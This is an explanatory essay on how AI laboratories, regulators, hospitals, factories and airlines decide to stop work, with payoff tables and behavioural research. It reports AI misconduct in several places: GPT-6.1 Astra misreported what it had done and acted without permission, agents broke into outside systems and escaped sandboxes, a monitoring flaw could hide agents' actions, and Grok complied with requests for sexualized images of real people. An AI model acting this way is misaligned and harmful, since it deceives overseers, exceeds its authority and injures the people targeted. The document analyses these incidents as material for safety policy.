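The appeals court relied on refusals by both the model and its developer. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and that Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The court thought this evidence made it reasonable to fear that the model would fail to cooperate during active operations.

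That fear has some basis, since a commander who depends on a tool needs to know when it will stop working. But a refusal to answer a researcher is weak evidence of what a model will do in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems. The court thus treated faults that Anthropic had already repaired as evidence that the company was a national security risk.

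The ruling may also affect how other developers train their models. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A company that wants defence contracts could avoid the same exclusion by accepting every lawful use and training its models to refuse government users less often. Some of the refusals it removed would be mistaken ones, but it would have little commercial reason to check whether it had also removed justified ones.

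## How AI laboratories treat stopping their own work

An AI laboratory can halt its own work by pausing a training run or by holding back a finished model. Either decision hurts the laboratory immediately, because its chips do less useful work, researchers wait for results, and customers may move to a rival's newer model. If stopping prevents an accident, the laboratory's accounts don't show the loss it avoided.

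Outsiders know little about the size of these costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to the company's research from new security standards, but gives no sum. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models do. Lost time may matter more than money or computing power. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that pace, a laboratory that delays by a month can lose its lead.

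Senior people mostly hold the power to order a stop. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the labs' policies from that year. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

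Because an advisory group can be overruled, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, proposes giving four groups a veto over risky decisions and an emergency stop button. It claims this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could only advise. That seems too confident, because Thiokol's vice-president of engineering changed his mind under pressure and might have given up a veto too.

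Since August 2026, OpenAI has also expected less senior staff to stop a run. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff had let an evaluation continue despite an alert, and OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

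### Why pausing alone is costly

Suppose two equally strong laboratories, A and B, each expect to earn $50 billion. If one pauses and the other continues, $20 billion of business moves to the other. Each laboratory that continues also risks causing a serious accident, which would bring lawsuits and new rules for the whole industry. The risk from one laboratory costs A and B an average of $15 billion each.

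| Earnings in billions of dollars | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 55 |
| **A continues** | A 55, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

Both laboratories would prefer a joint pause, which leaves each with $50 billion, to a race, which leaves each with $20 billion. But each laboratory earns $5 billion more by continuing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A simple promise to pause would not solve it, because each laboratory would gain by breaking the promise.

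Small changes to the numbers change the result. If a laboratory that continued alone gained only $10 billion, perhaps because some of its rival's customers stopped buying altogether, A would pause if it trusted B to pause too, so reliable information about B's plans might be enough. If each risk cost both laboratories $25 billion instead of $15 billion, either would do better by pausing even if the other continued.

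According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI also said that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and warned that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. The company proposed common thresholds that no developer would cross without showing that its safeguards worked. The proposal left open where the thresholds would lie and how a developer would pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model.

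### Shorter tests and weaker promises

OpenAI's founders once planned for this problem. Dario Amodei, who worked there before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed for a charter clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with, and assist, a rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. Tech Brew reports from Amodei's notes that this was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival, which allowed it to block the clause.

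In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. That month, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told The Verge that the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

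In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This could be true, and a short test can still be a good one. But the critics were mostly anonymous and the company was defending its own product, so we can't tell from either account whether the tests missed anything. The reports do suggest that the launch date was fixed and the testing had to fit around it.

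Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, which committed it to pausing if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and deployment among the features such policies share.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

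The payoff table supports part of this reasoning. A laboratory with a long lead loses fewer customers during a pause, and if only $10 billion of business would move instead of $20 billion, pausing alone becomes the better choice. But any laboratory can use the same argument, and if each one pauses only when it is well ahead, nobody pauses while several are close together. The old promise at least gave rivals and governments something definite to hold Anthropic to, though Anthropic might have broken it.

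### The stops of July to September 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times that summer. Its August announcement and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe most of these stops. Anthropic describes its own stops in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | Wrong action already found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face attack | Limited work resumed "fairly quickly"; some remained paused on 18 August | Yes |
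| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack, and concern about Astra | Two weeks | Yes, by another model |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Yes, by another model |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and its release | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | From 7 August; judged safe to release by 1 September | Not by Astra |
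| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its models' intrusions into three organizations | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Yes |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorized steps in internal tests | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Yes, in tests |

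(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

These were partial stops. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it paused the largest runs. A rival could not have told from outside how much OpenAI had slowed down.

OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow the release of its Astra model is the best example of a laboratory stopping before anything went wrong. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. The model had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously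 committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI was also following its own framework, which required stronger safeguards at that level and was written before the company knew which model it would delay.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold, but that its safeguards made release acceptable. Part of its evidence came from a simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

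The next version did worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without stopping to ask permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Even within a month, good results for one version were evidently weak evidence about the next.

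The September pause produced evidence that stopping was justified, which halts rarely do. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. But OpenAI found no easy way for them to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

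OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access. Three weeks later, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

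### How others responded

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Both companies committed on their own only to admitting evaluators, because that requires a laboratory to give up much less than slowing down would.

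Others saw less need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, so laboratories that wanted a binding joint pause could not count on the US government to enforce it.

When OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, urged Anthropic to hold back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. The recent Claude Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic a lead, so waiting would do it little harm. Because of legal concerns, the post asked Anthropic not to announce that it was holding back. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law, but a company that is complying with a law or a court order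 does not have that problem.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought such an order, asking a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies covering the whole industry, not one company. A laboratory facing the incentives in the payoff table would ask for the same thing, though this is also a convenient answer to a lawsuit. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards, which they hoped to form by early 2027.

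### New incentives or visible incidents

The timing suggests that the incidents caused most of the stops. All the stops came after the Hugging Face attack, and most came after a laboratory discovered something a model had already done. Even the decision about Astra's hacking ability came 18 days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack had set off a broader change in how laboratories thought about safety.

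The incidents may also have changed laboratories' incentives. Since July, OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Another serious breach would cost the company more than the earlier ones did, which could make pausing worthwhile, as it did in the example when the cost of an accident rose from $15 billion to $25 billion. The cost of a breach may fall again if attention fades.

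OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 while a rival was ahead, which looks like a stronger sign of change. But Altman told CNBC that this was the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The delay was also modest, since GPT-6.2 appeared about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

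The day after that release, OpenAI presented its stops as a policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. They could remain after the alarm that produced them fades, but none of the 2026 stops comes close to the harder test of pausing for several months with a rival ahead and no recent incident in the news.

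However, Goryachev (2026), citing a Financial Times report of 17 August, writes that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and that senior staff in other teams took over the work. That may bring the tests closer to the people who build the models, but it leaves no single group whose main job is to find reasons to stop.

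### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a larger change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make its own as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

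*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies this idea to training, when a model has no customers but can already break into other people's computer systems.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI reviews and pauses training runs. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the case triggers a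 plan to pause every affected run.

Requiring teams to prove that a run is safe mainly affects runs whose safety is uncertain. Suppose a laboratory plans 20 runs. Its tests show that 12 are safe and one is dangerous, but they are inconclusive about the other seven, one of which would cause a serious incident. If somebody has to prove danger to stop a run, 19 go ahead, including the one that causes the incident. Requiring proof of safety reduces that to 12, which prevents the incident but needlessly delays six safe runs. This is worthwhile if the incident would do more harm than the six delays.

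NASA's managers put the burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to stop, whereas OpenAI's proposal would put it on the people who want to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts already does this on a smaller scale. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thought OpenAI still assumed that training must happen, and would try to keep incidents few. He wanted training to go ahead only with a guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems.

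The proposal leaves OpenAI to judge its own evidence. The leaders who hold the vetoes are also responsible for the company's progress, and thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff. A safety case built from a list of known risks can cover every risk on the list and still miss an unknown one. OpenAI plans to make senior leaders directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. That would reward care as well as output, but a leader whose review suffers after an incident may also have less reason to look for one.

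In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also said they had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control.

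Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot check either side's account because the investigation is private. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking about risks. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

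## When institutions punish acting instead

OpenAI's safety cases would make the people who want to continue a training run prove that it is safe. American drug companies have worked under a similar rule since 1962, when Congress required them to prove that a new drug works before selling it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that seems pointless rather than send the patient home. In both drug approval and medical care, going ahead can bring more blame than stopping, so a general bias towards acting cannot fully explain how organizations treat halts.

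### Omission bias

Early research on omission bias, the tendency to blame harmful acts more than harmful inaction, looked at vaccination. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that killed 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely but could kill some children through side effects. Ritov and Baron asked how many vaccine deaths the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths should have accepted up to nine per 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted that many, and 23% would not accept any.

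The answers changed when the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The net number of lives saved was the same, but 47% now accepted nine deaths. Several students explained that in the original version the vaccine killed children who would otherwise have lived.

Missing information also made people less willing to act, but only when it concerned the risks of acting. In a later experiment with 30 students, Ritov and Baron mentioned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. This made 18 students less willing to vaccinate and only 3 more willing. When the vulnerable children were at risk from the flu instead, 8 students became less willing and 10 more willing.

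Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied how people judge someone who means to do harm. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 65% rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and one rated it as more immoral.

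The bias toward doing nothing was much weaker when people had to choose. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 other students to compare leaving an infection untreated, which carried a 20% risk of brain damage, with treating it, which carried a 15% risk. The students rated doing nothing higher in 13% of comparisons. When the risks were swapped, they preferred the more dangerous treatment in 2%. Ritov and Baron also acknowledge that most people in these studies showed no bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can favor acting.

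Newer work supports the effect on blame. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis story and another with 313 people online, each of whom read only one ending per story. They judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, but with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions.

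The vaccination evidence is more disputed. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenge the claim that this evidence shows a general preference for inaction. One objection is that asking people to trade one death rate against another is a complicated way to find out whether they would vaccinate.

People may also avoid acting because they foresee the blame. *The omission strategy* argues that how people judge acts and omissions can explain which they choose. The law can strengthen that motive. Ritov and Baron point out that American manufacturers were liable for injuries caused by the vaccines they made but not for deciding against making one. In 1987 the only US maker of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of its price for injury claims. The Sabin polio vaccine was safer overall than the Salk vaccine, but it occasionally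 causes polio, and its maker had been held liable for such cases. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, which sometimes fails to prevent polio.

### Drug approval

A patient injured by an approved drug has a prescription and a medical record as evidence, and possibly a lawyer. When patients die while a useful drug waits for approval, usually nobody can say which of them it would have saved. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has reason to fear wrongly approving a drug more than wrongly delaying one.

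The FDA's best-known success was a refusal to approve a drug. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide and asked its distributor for more evidence. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. People can rarely show that a halt was correct, but they could in this case because other countries had allowed the drug and thousands of children there were harmed.

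A regulator could still be right to demand strong evidence. Suppose 100 drugs reach their final trials and half of them work. Under the usual standard, a trial lets through 2.5% of the useless drugs and might detect 80% of the ones that work. If the regulator relaxed the standard to 25%, the same trial would detect about 98%.

| Out of 100 drugs | Strict standard (2.5%) | Loose standard (25%) |
|---|---|---|
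| Useless drugs approved | About 1 | About 12 |
| Working drugs rejected | 10 | About 1 |

The loose standard lets through about 11 more useless drugs and about nine more that work. It is worthwhile if rejecting a working drug does at least a quarter more harm than approving a useless one. That is likely for a fatal disease with no treatment, and unlikely for a mild disease with several.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) did this kind of calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using data on how much death and disability each one causes. For pancreatic cancer, the best standard would let through roughly a quarter of useless drugs, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it would let through between 1% and 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

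A fixed convention explains the finding better than fear of approving bad drugs alone. One threshold applied to very different diseases will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, whereas fear alone should make the standard too strict for all of them. The results depend on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. The FDA also applies the convention flexibly, often accepting weaker evidence for serious diseases with few treatments.

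The pressure can also shift from caution toward action when the people harmed by delay make themselves known. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already begun to speed up access under pressure from them.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give, or avoid giving, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ordering an unnecessary scan is an action, but it is often also a way of stopping, because the doctor asks for confirmation before sending a patient home.

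The incentives are the reverse of those in the payment example. A missed tumour can be traced to a particular patient, date and doctor's signature. An insurer pays for a needless scan, and the doctor may even earn money from it. Any harm from the radiation may appear decades later.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania when malpractice insurance there was expensive. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Most reported ordering extra tests or making extra referrals, but 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

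These figures probably overstate how much care is defensive. The doctors worked in high-risk specialties, and many had a financial interest in malpractice reform. The 93% is also a share of doctors, not tests, so a surgeon who ordered one needless scan a year could count the same as one who ordered ten a day. Doctors also may not know whether they ordered a particular test out of fear, habit or honest doubt.

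Kessler and McClellan (1996) avoided relying on self-reports by comparing hospital spending on elderly heart patients in states with and without limits on malpractice liability. Limits that directly reduced the pressure on doctors cut spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. So some of the care given under the stronger threat of lawsuits seems to have been unnecessary, though far less than one might infer from the 93%.

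### Sexualized images made with Grok

AI companies can also face swift punishment for letting a model act. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly undressed. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok complied with many requests and posted the results publicly.

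Officials responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and the European Commission later opened its own. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Grok should have refused each request, and this time its failure to refuse was as easy to see as any mistaken refusal. The person in the photograph could recognize herself, the image carried Grok's name, and the request often appeared just above it, so the failure could be detected within minutes. Similar images that users made privately would have been much harder to find, and the official response gives little indication of how regulators would have treated them.

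### Goalkeepers and football coaches

Some studies find a bias towards acting. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) examines 286 penalty kicks. The ball arrives so quickly that goalkeepers have to choose a direction at about the moment of the kick. They stayed in the centre only 18 times, although they saved 33% of those kicks, compared with 13% when they jumped.

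Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers jump because letting in a goal feels worse if they did nothing. Of the 32 professional goalkeepers they surveyed, 25 considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre. Most said they would feel equally bad about a goal whether they had jumped or stayed. Of the other 15, 11 said they would feel worse if they had stayed.

The advantage of staying still is smaller than it looks. Goalkeepers stayed for 18 kicks, and 10 of those (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks, so some goalkeepers may have guessed where the ball was going. If they had stayed for every kick and still saved 60% of those to the centre, they would have saved about 17% overall. The same calculation gives 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right. The 17% is uncertain, though, because the 60% comes from only ten kicks, of which goalkeepers saved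 six.

Kickers would also notice a goalkeeper who always stayed put. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) takes this into account, adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, and concludes that goalkeepers play very close to the best available strategy. *Replication: No action 'Bias' among elite soccer goalkeepers during penalty kicks* (Singh and Mukherjee, 2026) also rejects the idea that frequent jumping is evidence of bias. An online atlas of replications describes the new result as "statistically successful but flawed" in its entry for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*. The original study is therefore weak support for the idea that people act when they should stay still.

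The evidence from coaches is clearer, though it comes from invented stories. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) describes two football coaches whose teams both lose 3–0. One fielded three new players and the other changed nothing. Students said which coach would feel more regret. The table pools their answers from three experiments.

| Result of the previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who did nothing |
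|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Ratings of responsibility also depended on the earlier result. After an earlier loss, students gave the coach who did nothing 5.2 out of 7 and the coach who changed the team 3.2. After an earlier win, the ratings were 2.9 and 4.6. The earlier loss also had to be informative. When an amateur team had lost to professionals, students split almost evenly on which coach would feel more regret.

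### Blame for departing from what people expect

Kahneman and Miller's (1986) norm theory could reconcile these findings. They argue that a bad outcome feels worse when its cause was abnormal, because people can easily imagine the normal thing happening instead. Doing nothing is usually normal, so people regret acting, but after a heavy defeat, changing the team becomes normal and people regret leaving it alone.

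Applied to organizations, this suggests that people are blamed for any departure from what others expect. In a running process, people expect the next step, so stopping counts as acting. In a similar story used by Spranca and colleagues, a train is rolling towards some workmen, and a mechanic can switch it to another track. Leaving the moving train alone counted as doing nothing, and 21 of 32 students thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to let it roll towards three others. None thought the reverse.

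The rule would explain why Thiokol's engineers had to justify stopping a launch, since NASA's managers expected the countdown to continue. It would also explain why a drug company has to justify selling a new drug, since the FDA expects an unproven drug to stay off the market.

It would also explain why laboratories began to pause after the Hugging Face attack. Continuing as before started to look like the coach's decision to change nothing after losing 4–0. But repeated false halts are also a bad result, so they can make switching off a check seem like the normal response.

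Three findings limit the rule that organizations reward acting over stopping. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, varied the status quo separately from whether an act or an omission led to the worse outcome. People always judged acts that led to the worse outcome as worse than omissions that did, which suggests that they blame a harmful act partly because it is an act. When the outcome was the better one, the difference shrank or reversed. Jamison and colleagues found that people judged harmful acts as more immoral but expected more regret over harmful omissions, so studies of regret cannot show whom others will blame. The Presidential Commission criticized the Challenger launch even though, according to Vaughan, the managers had followed their organization's accepted practice.

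It is also easy to make the rule fit a case after the fact. In the Grok case, one could say that xAI expected its model to comply and that the public expected it to refuse, then choose whichever expectation supports the rule. A fair test has to establish what people expect before measuring blame, as Zeelenberg and colleagues did by varying the previous result.

### Blame for harming someone identifiable

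A rival explanation is that blame follows harm to people who can be identified. This explains many of the cases with fewer assumptions. In the payment example, only the delayed supplier is easy to identify. In drug approval, the regulator fears approving a drug because injured patients can be identified, while the people harmed by delay cannot. Grok's victims could identify themselves at once.

| Case | Departure from what people expect | Identifiable victims |
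|---|---|---|
| Students reluctant to vaccinate | Explains it if they see vaccination as the departure | Does not explain it: flu victims are as identifiable as vaccine victims |
| Doctors avoiding complicated patients | Does not explain it: patients expect doctors to treat them | Explains it: harm to someone turned away is hard to trace |
| Pressure to launch Challenger | Explains it | Does not explain it: everyone knew who the crew were |
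| Criticism after Challenger | Does not explain it if managers followed accepted practice | Explains it |
| Waymo's recall over school buses | Explains it: drivers must stop | Does not explain it: no child was hurt |
| Grok's images | Depends on whose expectations count | Explains it |

The vaccine experiments fit the rival explanation worst. A child who dies of flu is as real to the parents as one who dies of a vaccine, yet many students weighed the deaths differently. The export controls on Fable 5 also fit it poorly, since they came after a safeguard was bypassed, with no known victim.

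The Challenger disaster suggests that the two explanations may apply at different times. Before the launch, no one had been harmed, and the engineers who wanted to depart from the schedule had to defend themselves. After seven people died, the inquiry turned to the managers who had let the launch go ahead. Outcome bias would also lead people to judge those managers more harshly once they knew about the deaths. An experiment could separate these influences by independently varying whether people expect the process to continue, whether the person harmed is named, and whether the judges know the outcome.

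## What makes stopping easier and wrong actions visible

If people blame whoever departs from what they expect, an organization can protect those who stop by making stops an expected part of the work. Toyota did this on its assembly lines, and airlines do it with written rules for abandoning a landing. Other remedies reduce mistaken stops or uncover more wrong actions. The payment example shows roughly how much of each a company would need.

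### The cost of stopping

Every worker on a Toyota line is responsible for spotting defects as they occur and has an andon cord within reach. The first pull summons help, and the worker and the helpers try to fix the problem on the spot. If they can't, a second pull stops the entire line (Helper and Henderson, 2014, *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*).

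Stopping the line for a popular car model can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so it matters that workers can ask for help without stopping it. Suppose workers pull the cord for help 100 times in a week and each stop lasts two minutes. If every pull stopped the line, the stops would cost $2 million. If helpers fixed 95 of the problems while the cars kept moving, the other five stops would cost $100,000. Workers can then raise doubts that turn out to be unfounded, and supervisors have less reason to resent it.

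No rule can list every situation in which a worker should pull the cord, so Toyota relies on what Helper and Henderson call a relational contract, an agreement that nobody can fully write down in advance or prove broken afterwards. Both sides keep to it because they expect to go on working together. Workers break it if they pull the cord to get a rest or never pull it for fear of punishment, and supervisors break it if they punish a justified pull or cut jobs after workers suggest a faster way to do them.

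General Motors (GM) had an unusually good chance to learn how this worked. In 1984 it formed a joint venture with Toyota, called NUMMI, in a California plant that GM had closed two years earlier. Before the closure, unexcused absence had often exceeded 20%, and a senior union member had described relations with management as an "ongoing war". NUMMI hired 99% of its assembly workers from the plant's former staff and later matched the productivity and quality of Toyota's Japanese plants. The character of GM's workers therefore probably did not cause its difficulties elsewhere.

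GM's attempts to copy NUMMI were disappointing. A vice-president ordered one manager to have every square inch of NUMMI photographed and to make a GM plant look the same. The Van Nuys plant introduced some of NUMMI's practices, but it improved much less than NUMMI had and soon closed. Helper and Henderson take both stories from a radio programme, *This American Life*, so the details depend on what participants remembered decades later.

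Helper and Henderson think distrust was a large part of the problem. In 1984 GM said it wanted a union contract that supported teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo suggested it planned to use the contract to cut its workforce. Senior managers could promise a new relationship, but workers dealt with local managers, whose incentives had not changed. A GM manager who had tried to spread NUMMI's methods said the company did not fire plant managers who resisted them. Workers and supervisors also had to learn what the other side would count as cooperation, which they could not do just by looking at a plant.

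NUMMI's results suggest that a company gets little from installing a cord if workers expect to get in trouble for pulling it. The results can't show how much the cord achieved by itself, because the plant also trained workers to do several jobs and made teams responsible for improving the process.

### The authority to stop

Airline pilots have clear authority to stop a landing. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off its flight path or descending too quickly. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Under a no-fault policy, the airline also promises not to punish the crew for going around.

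Crews nearly always continue unstable approaches instead of going around. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) put compliance with go-around policies at about 3%. This figure comes from earlier studies, which found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews continued 95% to 97% of those. At the upper ends of those ranges, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, of which crews would continue 38,800 and abandon 1,200.

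To find out why, the Presage Group, a research firm, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world about a recent unstable approach. In the previous five years, just over half had gone around on at least one unstable approach and continued to land on at least one other. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall either a go-around or a landing.

| Answers from pilots who had done both | Recalled going around | Recalled landing |
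|---|---|---|
| The instability seemed risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| The company would support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers to land influenced it (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| The company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| The company reprimands continuing when unstable | 50% | 45% |
| "We should not have made that decision" (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

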